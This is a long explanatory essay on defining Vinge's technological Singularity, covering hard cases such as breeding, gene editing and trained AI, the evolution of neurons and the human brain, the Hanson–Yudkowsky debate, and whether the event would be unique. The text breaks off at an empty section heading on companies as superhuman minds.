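The words "by technology" describe how a mind comes into existence, not what it is made of. Vinge listed improvements to human biology among his routes, so if engineers redesigned a person's brain, that person would count, even if the brain were ordinary living tissue. A species that arose through natural selection would not count, however much more intelligent than humans it was.

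An unusual material doesn't make a mind's appearance a Singularity either. Vinge mentions Cairns-Smith's speculation that life may have begun as an adjunct to a more primitive kind of life based on growing crystals. If such crystals had evolved into minds cleverer than people, the appearance of those minds would not be a Singularity, because nobody would have made them.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers separated artificial from biological minds partly by material. He used DNA as a rough test of what is biological, and stipulated that people with brain implants count as artificial. He thought it was not obvious that an enhanced but wholly biological brain should count as AI+, his term for a level above the most intelligent human. A gene-edited genius without an implant therefore satisfies Vinge's wording but may not be an AI+. Vinge's wording fits the threshold definition better, because whether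 people use gene editing or implants, they have found out how to make a mind better than their own.

### Why natural selection doesn't count

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion needs an initial designer. Chalmers called this designer, which may be a human, AI₀, and the first AI+ it creates AI₁. AI₁ should be able to create something more intelligent than anything AI₀ could have created, and so on for each later system.

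Natural selection has no equivalent of AI₀. It can produce a brain over many generations because some variants leave more offspring than others. No intelligence designs that brain, so there is no designer for it to surpass and then replace.

Parents often have a child who is cleverer than either of them, but they don't use their intelligence to make the child clever, and a clever child is no better than anyone else at the biological process of producing clever children. Chalmers called a method of creating intelligence *extendible* if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent results. Reproduction isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. In a footnote he granted that evolution might count as an indirect case of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, but he set it aside because he took "creation" to involve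 a more direct mechanism.

One objection to this reasoning is that it relies on the intelligence explosion, which the threshold definition is not supposed to presuppose. Another is that a superhuman species that evolved naturally could presumably design better minds and start an explosion too, so the definition can't exclude such a species for mattering less. The reason for excluding it must be that its arrival wouldn't show whether minds can build minds better than themselves, as a technological creation would.

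### Hard cases

The table assumes that each process has eventually produced a mind above a fixed baseline, and asks whether that would be a Singularity.

| Case | Was there a technology? | Was there a creation? | Did anyone intend a better mind? | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection for cleverer humans | No | No | No | No |
| Selective breeding | Yes, a simple one | Yes, over generations | Yes | Yes |
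| Embryo selection | Yes | Doubtful after one round, yes after many | Yes | Yes, after many rounds |
| Gene editing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Education and the Flynn effect | Yes, in a broad sense | Yes, if changing an existing mind is enough | Partly | Only with a very low baseline |
| A network that wakes up unplanned | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| An AI from evolutionary search or training that nobody understands | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |

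Selective breeding of people would be monstrous, but it would count as a technology because it is a deliberate method of producing minds. It needs no laboratory, only control over who has children with whom. Ordinary courtship might also raise intelligence through the choices of intelligent beings. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, mentions theories of runaway sexual selection, in which everyone tries to mate with whoever seems even slightly smarter. But courtship generally isn't a technology, because people in love generally don't choose partners with the intention of changing later generations, as a breeder does.

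In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises, say, ten eggs, estimates from the DNA which embryo is likely to become the most intelligent person, and implants that one. The same parents could have conceived any of the ten without help, so the clinic has chosen a mind but hardly created one. If the clinic could breed each round of embryos from the best of the last, it would build up combinations of genes that would practically never occur by chance. Anyone who still called this only choosing would have to say the same of producing an AI by evolutionary search, in which a computer generates variants of a program and keeps the best. Gene editing doesn't raise the question of whether choosing counts as creating, because the technicians write part of the genome themselves.

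Education is also an awkward case, because it may already have met the definition. Chalmers listed it with genes, drugs and surgery as a way to enhance a brain, and Vinge wrote that every improvement in access to information is in some sense an increase over natural intelligence. Taken literally, Vinge's claim would mean that the printing press created greater-than-human intelligence. Better schooling is also a common explanation for the Flynn effect, the twentieth-century rise in IQ test scores. If the baseline is the average person of 1900, schools may have helped to produce greater-than-human intelligence long ago.

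The words "by technology" don't exclude ordinary schooling, because a teaching method is a technique and Vinge's phrase doesn't require any hardware. Schooling can't be excluded for creating no new person either, because Vinge's route through computer interfaces also works on people who already exist. A higher baseline, such as the best person in each field, does exclude it. If a new way of teaching took ordinary pupils past that level, it would be hard to deny that a Singularity had happened.

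### Whether anyone has to intend it

Vinge expected the event to surprise people, perhaps even the researchers responsible. He imagined them protesting that all the earlier models had been catatonic and that "we were just tweaking some parameters". These researchers deliberately built the model and changed its parameters, but they didn't expect this change to wake it up.

Engineers build computer networks so that people can send messages and share files, and none of them needs to be trying to make a mind. Vinge still counted a network that wakes up, and he noted that the developers of intelligence amplification mostly don't recognise it for what it is. So the makers must intend to make something, but it doesn't have to be a superhuman mind.

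There is another reason to think that a Singularity need not be intended. Suppose two laboratories run the same training program on the same data. One hopes for superintelligence and the other for a better translation service, and both end up with the same superhuman system. It would be strange if only the first laboratory had brought about a Singularity.

Makers don't have to understand what they have made, either. To train an AI, engineers choose the data, a learning procedure and a measure of success, and the procedure adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers. The engineers don't write the resulting mechanisms, and nobody knows in detail how they work. Chalmers doubted in 2010 that anyone would get to AI by writing the whole program directly, and thought that if AI was possible at all, a learning or evolutionary process should be able to produce it. Yudkowsky imagined an intelligence explosion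 starting in a "soup of self-modifying systems" under a program that scores their fitness. A definition that required understanding would exclude the most likely candidates. It would also conflict with the ordinary use of "make", since brewers made beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was.

An evolutionary search resembles natural selection because both combine blind variation with a filter. But people set up the search and chose the filter, and if the results disappoint them, they can change the filter and start again.

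### Stone tools, cooking and the growth of the brain

The hardest case for the definition is humanity itself. Technology may have helped to produce the human brain, although nobody planned it. Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016), in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*, collected brain volumes for the hominins, meaning humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. These are some of them:

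| Species | Lived (million years ago) | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.7–3.0 | 375–550 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.4–1.4 | 510–650 |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.8–0.3 | 850–1,200 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 0.65–0.2 | 1,100–1,370 |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | 0.45–0.03 | 1,200–1,500 |
| *Homo sapiens* | from about 0.2 | 1,250–1,400 |

Stone tools are older than most of this growth. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates the oldest known tools, from Lomekwi in Kenya, to about 3.3 million years ago, when brains were still about the size of a chimpanzee's. Hand-axes appeared about 1.75 million years ago, around the same time as *Homo erectus*.

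Tools could have affected brains through *gene-culture coevolution*, in which learned habits change which genes spread, and those genes then change which habits people can learn. In the best-known example, which is recent, genes that let adults digest milk became common in some populations after they began to keep herds. Similarly, Stone Age hominins who were better at learning to make and use tools could have got more food and left more children. Their descendants could then have mastered harder techniques, which would have favoured still better learners.

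Some experiments with living people make this plausible. Key describes work by Hecht and colleagues, who taught people to make hand-axes of the later Stone Age kind. Those with a certain pattern of white matter, the brain's wiring, under the left frontal lobe were better at it, so natural selection could have acted on this difference. The training also changed connections between the frontal and parietal regions. These results show that the mechanism could work, but not that it enlarged brains two million years ago.

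Larger brains also need more energy, and a human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's supply. In 1995 Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the *expensive-tissue hypothesis*, according to which a richer diet allowed hominins to manage with a smaller gut. The gut also uses a lot of energy, and the energy saved could support a larger brain. Aiello and Wheeler mentioned only in passing that a better diet required more complex foraging. Key treats this step as central, because sharp tools would have made meat and other rich foods easier to get.

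Richard Wrangham's *cooking hypothesis* gives fire the main role. As *The discovery of fire by humans* explains it, hominins in open country could not live on fruit and herbs all year, as forest apes do, and had to turn to meat, roots and tubers, which are hard to digest raw. Wrangham and his colleagues think *Homo erectus* solved this problem by cooking, about 1.7 million years ago, citing its small teeth as part of the evidence. Nautilus' *The Rise of the Fire Creatures* reports that cooking makes the starch in potatoes about twenty times more digestible.

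### How well the evidence holds up

The main problem with the cooking hypothesis is timing. Cornélio and colleagues found no strong evidence that hominins controlled fire before about 790,000 years ago, at a site in Israel, and by then brains had already more than doubled in size. They concluded that cooking was neither necessary nor sufficient for the growth. They also calculated that small changes in body size could free much energy for the brain. In their model, a gorilla that slimmed from 110 to 100 kilograms could support about 60 billion neurons on the same food instead of 33 billion, which is close to the estimate for *Homo erectus*. In a feeding experiment, mice got no more energy from cooked beef than from raw, but this matters less because Wrangham's case relies heavily on roots and tubers.

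New finds have since moved the date for fire. *New evidence for Early Pleistocene use of fire at Wonderwerk Cave* describes burned bones from a cave in South Africa, which the researchers identified by how they glow under strong light. Exame's *O fogo pode ter entrado na história humana muito antes do imaginado* (2026) gives their age as between 1.07 and 1.79 million years. The bones lay about 30 metres inside the cave, where a wildfire is unlikely to have reached them. The older end of that range would fit Wrangham's argument very well, but outside experts called the evidence indirect and noted that there is no sign of cooking. The Wonderwerk researchers think early *Homo* probably collected fire from natural blazes and kept it going until it went out. The earliest good evidence that anyone could *make* fire is much younger, at about 400,000 years. It comes from a site in England where people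 had brought in pyrite to strike sparks, as ARY News' *Neanderthals made fire 350,000 years earlier than thought, study finds* (2026) reports.

Even the earliest date for Wonderwerk is later than the start of brain growth. *Correlates of Vocal Tract Evolution in Late Pliocene and Pleistocene Hominins* cites a model in which the trend in brain size changed about 2.1 million years ago. Something other than cooking must therefore have started the growth, though cooking may have supported it later.

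Many of the rival explanations, however, also involve technology. *A bioenergetic approach favors the preservation and protection of prey, not cooking* argues that early humans used fire to preserve meat and keep scavengers away, and that cooking isn't needed to explain small teeth because cutting food with stone tools also reduces chewing. *Fermentation technology as a driver of human brain expansion* proposes fermented food instead. If either is right, Wrangham identified the wrong technology, but some technology would still have contributed to the growth of early humans' brains.

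Tests of the expensive-tissue hypothesis have had mixed results. Ana Navarrete and colleagues compared 100 species of mammals, including 23 primates, and found no tendency for larger brains to go with smaller guts. Bezerra, Helle and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the expensive-tissue hypothesis' prediction of inter-tissue competition using causal modelling*, scanned 70 women to look for a trade-off within living humans. They estimated that greater investment in the brain went with less in muscle and organs, but the estimate was so uncertain that the true effect could be zero or the reverse. They also couldn't measure the gut, which moves too much during a scan. For now, the trade-off with the gut looks doubtful, but it is secure that large brains need a good diet.

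Researchers also disagree over whether selection steadily favoured larger brains. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls and found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. They noted that this pattern fits a feedback between brains and culture or technology, though it would also fit a feedback with social life or language.

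Hubbe and Harvati (2026), in *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, reached a very different result when they compared six models of evolution with the shapes of 87 skulls. For the main change in the braincase on the line to *Homo sapiens*, a random walk, in which each step is as likely to go one way as the other, received 96% of the statistical support. Steady selection in one direction received under 4%. This seriously challenges the idea that tools caused brains to grow. But Hubbe and Harvati had to sort the skulls into a handful of groups, and with so few steps between groups, a real trend is hard to tell from chance. When they left out or merged some groups on the Neanderthal line, other models fitted best. Unlike Püschel and colleagues, they also did not correct for body size.

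Tools alone clearly weren't enough to produce larger brains. *Paranthropus boisei*, a heavy-jawed human relative that lived until about 1.2 million years ago, probably made simple stone tools, yet its brain stayed at around 500 cm³. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives the example of *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species from Indonesia that made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 cm³.

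So technology probably played some part in producing early humans, but how large a part is uncertain. Its role may also have been permissive. *Through Time and Across Traits* describes the expensive-tissue hypothesis as one on which brain growth was "energetically enabled rather than directly driven". On that view, better food allowed brains to grow but doesn't explain why larger brains were an advantage.

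### What the definition has to add

Vinge's wording excludes the origin of humans only because its baseline is human intelligence, which the first humans can't have exceeded. If *Homo habilis* had used a matching definition with its own intelligence as the baseline, the arrival of *Homo erectus* might have satisfied it.

The same process could continue. Yudkowsky cites molecular evidence that human genes may have changed up to a hundred times faster since farming began, although much of this change may concern milk, wheat and skin colour. Over the next 50,000 years, city life might happen to favour cleverer people until the average person is more intelligent than anyone alive today. Technology would then be among the causes of greater-than-human intelligence, but few people would call this a Singularity.

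A condition about speed would exclude natural selection, which is slow, but any cut-off would be arbitrary. Yudkowsky gives the standard formulas for natural selection: a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a probability of only about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and doing so takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the size of the population. With a 1% advantage and a population of 10,000, the chance is 2% and the time is about 1,840 generations, or some 46,000 years. But a breeding programme that took a thousand years would also be slow, and it would still be a creation. A speed condition would also let in the wrong cases. If a chemical spill caused a lucky mutation, and a child born the next year outthought everyone alive, the change would be fast and caused by technology, but nobody would have created that mind by technology.

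The definition can require design only in a weak sense. Requiring a plan of the finished mind would exclude every AI that comes from training, and requiring the aim of creating a superhuman mind would exclude a computer network that becomes one without anyone intending it. It is enough that someone deliberately makes or alters the thing that becomes the mind. This weak condition still excludes the brains of Stone Age hominins, who deliberately made hand-axes but not brains.

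The directness Chalmers asked for has to concern what the technology acts on. It can't mean a small number of steps, because an evolutionary search may run for a million generations. Gene editing acts on the genome and training acts on the program, but a hand-axe acts on a carcass. It affected hominin genomes only because some hominins ate better than others, which changed who survived and reproduced. The directness condition excludes only this genetic effect. Learning to make a hand-axe changes the learner's brain directly, as Hecht's experiment showed, so a hominin's upbringing is a case of education. As with modern schools, the baseline therefore has to include whatever people of the time ordinarily learned.

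Weak design and directness together give a workable reading of "by technology", in which someone sets out to make or alter something, using a method that itself forms or selects it, and the result is a mind above the baseline. This includes breeding, gene editing, trained AI and the accidental network, and excludes *Homo erectus*, the chemical spill and the slow effect of cities. Under this reading, a government that bred its citizens for intelligence over those 50,000 years would create a Singularity, but city life would not, even if it produced exactly the same genes. Anyone who cares only about what such people could do has no reason to keep the words "by technology".

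## How far neurons and human evolution resemble the predicted event

Nobody designed the first neurons or the first human minds, so neither was a Singularity under the threshold definition. They may still have changed the world as a Singularity would. When Vinge tried to imagine the world a month or two after the Singularity, he offered only one analogy, the rise of humankind.

### Vinge's comparison

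Vinge compared how quickly different processes solve problems. Under natural selection, he wrote, "the world acts as its own simulator". Animals born with slightly thicker fur, for example, leave more young if it suits the climate. People can skip most of this process by imagining the result. A person can consider whether wearing a bearskin would keep out the cold, while thicker fur would take generations to evolve.

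Vinge thought that people can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run what-if simulations in their heads. He expected machines to run these simulations much faster still, creating a world as radically different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

"Thousands of times" is a conservative estimate. A mutation with a 1% advantage can take about 46,000 years to spread, so someone who thinks of an equally useful improvement in a week is about 2.4 million times faster. This comparison leaves out the centuries in which nobody thinks of the improvement.

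But imagination helps only if it is accurate, and a faster thinker may still have to wait for facts. A plant breeder who thought a million times faster would still wait years for an apple seedling to bear fruit. A machine could avoid the wait with a good enough simulation of the tree, but building one would take a lot of data from real trees. The last step in Vinge's series could therefore greatly speed up mathematics, where most of the work is thinking, but speed up plant breeding much less.

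Vinge also moved almost directly from natural selection to people, but much of the speed he credited to people began with nervous systems. He granted that animals can make inventions, but thought they often do so no faster than natural selection. Yet a crow can learn in a day which bins contain food, and rats at a fork in a maze seem to try out each path in their heads before choosing.

### What neurons changed

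Cells can signal to their neighbours by releasing molecules that drift across the gap. This works well over short distances, but the drift time grows with the square of the distance. A typical small molecule takes about a tenth of a second to drift across a cell and about a day to drift one centimetre. A neuron instead sends an electrical pulse along a fibre and usually releases a chemical only at the far end. Even at half a metre per second, which is slow for a nerve, the pulse travels one centimetre in 20 milliseconds.

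In a 2008 blog debate, Yudkowsky suggested that neurons may have made large moving animals possible by letting an animal several centimetres long react on one side of its body to a touch on the other. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts from that debate.

Neurons also made extensive learning possible, because experience can strengthen or weaken the connections between them. If a new predator arrives, a fish that can learn may come to fear it after one narrow escape, while natural selection may need many generations to change the fears that fish inherit.

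These changes did not all come at once. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, distinguishes three stages in the way animal bodies coordinate themselves. At first, unspecialised cells coordinated with one another. Later, some cells, including neurons, specialised in coordination, and later still these cells formed tissues and organs. Nejad Kourki compares this sequence with a scheme by Barron, Halina and Klein, in which nervous systems went through five transitions:

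- **Networks of neurons** carried signals between different parts of the body.
- **Centralised nervous systems** brought many of those signals together.
- **Recurrence** let signals loop back through a circuit.
- **Lamination** arranged circuits in layers.
- **Reflection** gave a nervous system some control over its own processing.

The first neurons therefore began a long series of changes, and most of the abilities that people associate with brains came later.

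Learning and memory do not always require neurons. A slime mould, a single cell, can learn to ignore a bitter but harmless substance after crossing it repeatedly. A Venus flytrap, which uses electrical signals, normally closes only if something touches its trigger hairs twice within about 20 seconds, so it retains a trace of the first touch. Swimming bacteria compare the chemicals around them now with those of a few seconds ago.

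Whether these abilities count as cognition depends on how broadly one uses the word. Nejad Kourki describes a warning by Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims that if any response or regulation counts, cognition no longer differs from life's other functions. Restricting the word to fairly rapid and reversible coordination would still not limit it to animals with neurons. Neurons made learning far more extensive, but no sharp line separated organisms that could learn from those that couldn't.

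### When neurons arose, and whether they arose twice

The first neurons probably appeared more than 600 million years ago. Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* (2026) dates the first animals to between 600 and 800 million years ago, and *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net* dates the origin of nervous systems to about 600 million years ago. The oldest type of nervous system is probably the nerve net, a mesh of neurons that *Revisiting nerve nets* describes as having no thick cords or clusters of cell bodies. Jellyfish still have such nets. Early animal fossils are too sparse to show when the first neuron appeared, so biologists infer its history from living animals.

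Jellyfish and human neurons use very similar molecular machinery, which is good evidence of a common origin. Researchers disagree about whether neurons evolved separately in comb jellies, transparent sea predators that look a little like jellyfish but belong to a separate group. If the ancestors of sponges, which have no neurons, were the first to branch off from all other animals, the simplest explanation is that neurons arose once, after the split.

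In 2008 Casey Dunn and colleagues compared thousands of gene sequences from 77 organisms and found that the ancestors of comb jellies had branched off first. If that family tree is right, neurons either arose twice or arose once and later disappeared in sponges and in placozoans, which are tiny blob-shaped animals. *Molecular and electrophysiological properties underlying calcium signaling in muscle cells of ctenophores* describes the same two possibilities, and adds that sponges and placozoans might still have neurons in a form that nobody recognises.

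Evidence since then has supported different versions of the family tree. Scientific American reports that the genetic changes that would settle the question may have accumulated over less than five million years, and that some 600 million years of later change have obscured them. In 2023 Darrin Schultz and colleagues compared the positions of genes on chromosomes, which change more rarely than the genes' sequences, and found strong support for comb jellies having branched off first. Richard Copley later challenged their statistics.

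Jacob Steenwyk and Nicole King cautiously favored sponges in November 2025. In January 2026 they said they would retract their paper because of errors that Dunn and his colleagues had found. Dunn thinks the corrected data strongly support comb jellies. The comb-jelly tree now looks somewhat more likely, but it doesn't settle whether neurons arose twice.

The anatomy gives some support to the idea that nervous systems evolved twice. Neurons in most animals are separate cells that communicate across junctions called synapses, whereas neurons in parts of the comb jelly's body are fused together. *Neural connectome of the ctenophore statocyst* reconstructed about 900 cells from one organ of a five-day-old comb jelly and found a new type of fused neuron with several nuclei. But nervous systems with a common origin could have become very different over 600 million years.

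On any of these accounts, neurons did not start runaway growth in intelligence. The ancestors of today's jellyfish had neurons hundreds of millions of years ago, and jellyfish still have fairly simple nervous systems. If neurons resemble the Singularity, the resemblance must be in their effects on individual animals and in what they eventually made possible.

### Replicators, brains and language

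Yudkowsky looked for turning points in *optimisation*, his word for any process that produces results very unlikely to occur by chance. His post "The First World Takeover" (19 November 2008) begins long before brains existed. A star that burned unusually long did not pass this quality on to other stars. The things that existed were those that formed easily or lasted long, and something with a one-in-a-trillion chance of forming would take about a trillion tries.

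The first *replicator*, a molecule or set of molecules that made copies of itself, changed this. Yudkowsky supposed that it had a probability of 10⁻³⁰ of forming by chance. If it made 10 billion copies, the pattern would become 10¹⁰ times more common. He thought copying errors were more important than the number of copies, because some faulty copies replicated better, became common and produced new errors. Chance variation now started from the best results so far instead of from scratch, and Yudkowsky called this a search.

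He imagined replacing several tons of early replicators with a few dozen modern cells to show that the search mattered more than the amount of material. There would be much less living matter, but life would be billions of years further along.

His next great turning point was the human mind. He called earlier animal brains "pieces but not players". A cat learns throughout its life, but its knowledge disappears when it dies. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither could work out how to build the other's. Humans can design a huge range of things and pass on their skills through language and writing. Natural selection takes millions of years to produce a complex new design, whereas a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

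This *cumulative culture* lets each generation start from what earlier people discovered. People inherited bread, boats and the calendar, and few could have invented even one of them alone. Some animals have a limited form of this culture. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their mothers, but their techniques hardly improve over the generations.

Vinge's comparison of simulation speeds leaves out what culture adds. An isolated person could run thousands of what-ifs, but the answers would be lost when that person died. Language lets people share their answers, so a society can learn much more than any of its members could in a lifetime.

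In Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008), two observers, neither of whom has ever seen an intelligence, argue about early humans, and both badly underestimate what people will achieve. The Believer predicts that only in a billion years will brains be able to design a machine with a thousand parts in as little as a decade. The Skeptic thinks even this is absurd, because animals have had brains for hundreds of millions of years without doing anything of the kind.

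A commenter asked how the story differed from a surface analogy. Yudkowsky agreed that it was one, and said that if it proved anything, the debate would have ended. He wanted to show how surprising intelligence would have seemed to anyone who had never encountered it. As another commenter noted, the story makes a radical change look possible but has no bearing on how probable it is.

Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI to go beyond both precedents. Natural selection shapes genes, but genes rarely change how natural selection works. He counted sex among the exceptions, because it lets selection combine genes from two parents. Human inventions likewise build on one another while the brain that produces them stays much the same. An AI able to rewrite its own program could improve its ability to make further improvements. He compared this only to the dawn of life, and said even that comparison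 gave no basis for extrapolating a trend.

### Hanson on analogies

In "Abstraction, Not Analogy", posted the same day as "The First World Takeover", Hanson objected to dividing comparisons into superficial and deep ones. In his example, a hammer's mass and volume matter to someone who plans to carry it in a tool kit, while its texture and colour matter to someone who plans to hang it on a wall as a decoration. A mask with the same texture and colours is therefore a good comparison for decorating, but is no help in estimating the hammer's weight.

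Hanson compared AI with the past several times, but he objected to loose analogies because they rely on features that offer too little insight for the purpose. He preferred concepts from research on innovation and economic growth, which many researchers had tried out on other cases, to the ideas about optimisation that Yudkowsky had worked out on his own.

Yudkowsky replied that one must ask where such concepts come from. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates from the fact that it killed other people, or from what it does to nerves and muscles. The second method can also work for a poison that nobody has drunk. He thought self-improving AI was new in this way, and that Hanson had already assumed most of his conclusion by grouping it with human brains, farming and industry.

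Hanson had also checked Yudkowsky's account against the fossil record. He took the account to predict that natural selection and human culture brought the largest increases in the growth of capabilities, followed by a second group of cells, sex, writing and science. A standard list of dramatic fossil events has simple cells at 3.8 billion years ago, chains of cells at 3.5 billion, complex cells at 1.8 billion, sexual reproduction at 1.1 billion and animals at 0.6 billion. At most two of these five events are in the second group, and none is in the first. Hanson acknowledged that the record is poor, but found little support in it for Yudkowsky's ranking.

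Yudkowsky answered that fossils and population figures measure the wrong thing. A new type of wolf that used 10% more energy and was 20% better at hunting could replace the old type, but a fixed supply of prey could then support fewer wolves than before. So a better design doesn't have to increase the population. This is a good reason to distrust the fossil test, but it also makes Yudkowsky's account harder to check. Hanson replied that if Yudkowsky couldn't connect his ideas to the historical record, he needed to connect them to some other data.

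They also disagreed about why humans got so far ahead of other animals. Hanson thought the main reason was that innovations rarely pass from one species to another. Chimpanzees could not acquire useful human genes or most human ideas, whereas human groups often copy one another. He therefore expected advances in AI to spread among competitors and limit anyone's lead. Yudkowsky answered that people couldn't simply install an AI's improved algorithm in their own brains. Both may be right, because one AI could copy another's improvements easily while people could not. The human lead over chimpanzees would then be a good comparison for the gap between AI and people, but not for the gap between two AIs.

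### Vinge on bacteria

Vinge offered a different biological comparison in a short essay written for a British science-fiction convention in 1996 and included with his 1998 replies to Hanson's commentators. He wrote that many people fear superhuman minds would treat them as people treat animals. He thought bacteria were a better model for competition among such minds.

Bacteria can pass genes even to distant relatives, so one can acquire antibiotic resistance from another. Vinge compared bacteria to a library containing some 4 billion years of solutions. Bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen disappeared from the open surface almost 2 billion years ago, but they survive elsewhere and their solutions are still available.

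He imagined billions of connected minds, many of them superhuman, that would join to work on a large problem and split up for smaller ones. Minds that lost a competition would continue to contribute. He compared them to business corporations, whose knowledge can survive when the business fails.

The bacterial comparison concerns life after the Singularity more than the event itself. It is also weak evidence that superhuman minds would be kind to people, because bacteria compete and consume one another as well as share genes. But gene exchange shows that organisms without neurons can acquire new abilities during their lives, and that solutions could spread widely long before language existed. It gives bacteria something like culture's shared store of knowledge, but they cannot imagine an untested solution and judge whether it will work.

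### Major transitions and human–AI individuals

The best-known list of turning points in evolution comes from the 1995 book *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, by the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry. The list includes the joining of genes into chromosomes and of single cells into multicellular organisms, and ends with human societies and language. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also stressed changes in how life stores and passes on information. Neurons were not on the original list, but Eva Jablonka and Marion Lamb later argued for including the nervous system. Nejad Kourki reports that Szathmáry has said he and Maynard Smith considered it for a revised version.

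Many biologists now use a narrower idea, called a transition in individuality, in which things that used to reproduce separately become parts of a larger whole that reproduces as a unit. Human cells are an example, since most leave no descendants outside the body. Mitochondria, which supply much of a cell's energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently.

Neurons do not qualify under this narrower idea, because they are specialised cells inside an individual that already existed. Researchers disagree about whether human culture qualifies. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal by Andersson and Czárán that a closed human group together with its culture formed a higher-level individual at least half a million years ago. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, thinks that language and tools changed human evolution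 without producing new evolutionary individuals.

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggested in the journal *PNAS* in September 2025 that humans and AI could together become a new kind of evolutionary individual. In their paper's opening paragraphs, which Bownds (2025) reprinted in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, they imagine an AI embedded throughout society that learns from people and shapes them in return. The Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025) quotes them saying that AI could become a "core architectural element of an emerging collective individual". The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes one possible future in which people provide energy and reproduction while AI handles information.

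Mutual dependence alone would not make humans and AI a new individual, because the combination also has to be inherited. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposed that parents' AI devices could pass their algorithms to their children's devices. If some human–AI pairs then had more descendants than others, natural selection could act on the pairs as units. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* contrasts this with an AI that guides human affairs but has no descendants. Such an AI could influence which people reproduce, but the combination would not be a full new individual because it would not itself reproduce.

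A new individual of this kind need not be a Singularity. If children inherited AI systems of ordinary ability, the pairs could evolve as units without any mind exceeding the human baseline. A superhuman computer that nobody copied would be a Singularity without forming a new evolutionary individual. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, also separates the two questions, asking what more a human–AI combination would need to be a single cognitive individual.

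The comparison is more informative about who would be in control. Mitochondria are essential to complex cells, but they have lost most of their genes and depend on the nucleus. Rainey argues that selection on a human–AI combination would not depend on which partner had created the other, so people could end up in a similar position. Merging with AI could have this result whether or not the AI is superhuman.

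### The three events compared

| | First neurons | Human minds | The Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | Natural selection | Natural selection, perhaps with help from tools and learned habits | Existing minds, using technology |
| **Duration** | Unknown, perhaps millions of years | Over 2 million years of brain growth, with culture still accumulating | Not fixed by the definition; Vinge expected a very fast change |
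| **What it sped up** | Signals within the body, and learning within a lifetime | The search for solutions and their spread between people | Probably research and invention, though the definition doesn't require it |
| **Could the new thing redesign itself?** | No | Only slightly, through education and other changes in how people use their brains | Possibly, especially if it is a computer program |

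The strongest similarity is in what became faster. Neurons let animals learn from their own mistakes, so fewer changes in behaviour had to wait for natural selection. Human minds could test many ideas without acting on them, and language spread the results. Superhuman machines could test still more ideas, at least where they had an accurate simulation.

Human minds are the closer precedent, because what people learn can accumulate. Most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies, so faster learning alone did not speed up progress from one generation to the next. A superhuman AI could keep its results and pass them to other machines, much as people do with writing.

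Neither precedent is evidence that the change would be sudden. Hundreds of millions of years separate the first neurons from the first humans, and humans spent most of their history making fairly simple tools. Technology can work much faster than natural selection, but that argument for speed doesn't depend on any resemblance to neurons or early humans.

A mind that redesigns itself also has no good precedent. Sex changed how natural selection works, and schooling changes how people think, but neither lets a brain rebuild itself according to a plan. Hanson warned that even an AI able to change every part of itself might not know which changes would be improvements. How quickly such an AI could improve depends on how hard improvements are to find and test, and the history of brains gives little evidence about that.

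The clearest difference is the cause. Neurons and human minds evolved without being designed by earlier cells or primates. Neither case involved the technological creation that defines a Singularity, so they resemble it only in what it might lead to.

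## Whether the event would be the only one of its kind

If the baseline for human intelligence is fixed, technology can create the first greater-than-human mind only once. That makes the Singularity unique, but only in the way the first printed book was. People who call it unlike anything before usually mean that it would start a new kind of process, and that claim needs an argument.

### The argument for uniqueness

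The argument runs in four steps:

1. Minds make technology.
2. Until now, technology has not made minds better than those of its makers.
3. A mind better than its makers can take over the making of technology, including the making of minds.
4. So once such a mind exists, the makers improve along with what they make, which has never happened before.

Yudkowsky gave the example of people with brain–computer interfaces, who would probably use their extra intelligence to design the next generation of interfaces. The people who used those would be even better designers. Steam engines also helped people build better steam engines, for instance by pumping water out of coal mines, but the engineers who came after James Watt had the same kind of brain as he did.

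The second step holds only if the makers' minds, like the baseline, include the ordinary tools and education of their time, because schooling and computers also improve people's thinking. The third step requires the new mind to be better specifically at designing minds. A machine could surpass people in most fields and still be a mediocre AI researcher, or its owners might never assign it to AI research.

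The threshold definition names only the event and includes none of this. Yudkowsky asked that a thesis keep its premises separate from its conclusion. Here, the creation of a better mind is a premise, and the new process is the conclusion. If the first superhuman machine spent all its time writing poetry, the Singularity would have happened, but the conclusion would be false. Hanson's summary of Vinge, that big changes will come when superhumans exist, combines an event with a forecast. If the whole summary were the definition, superhumans could arrive and change little without counting as evidence against the forecast, because their arrival would not qualify as a Singularity.

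### Companies as superhuman minds

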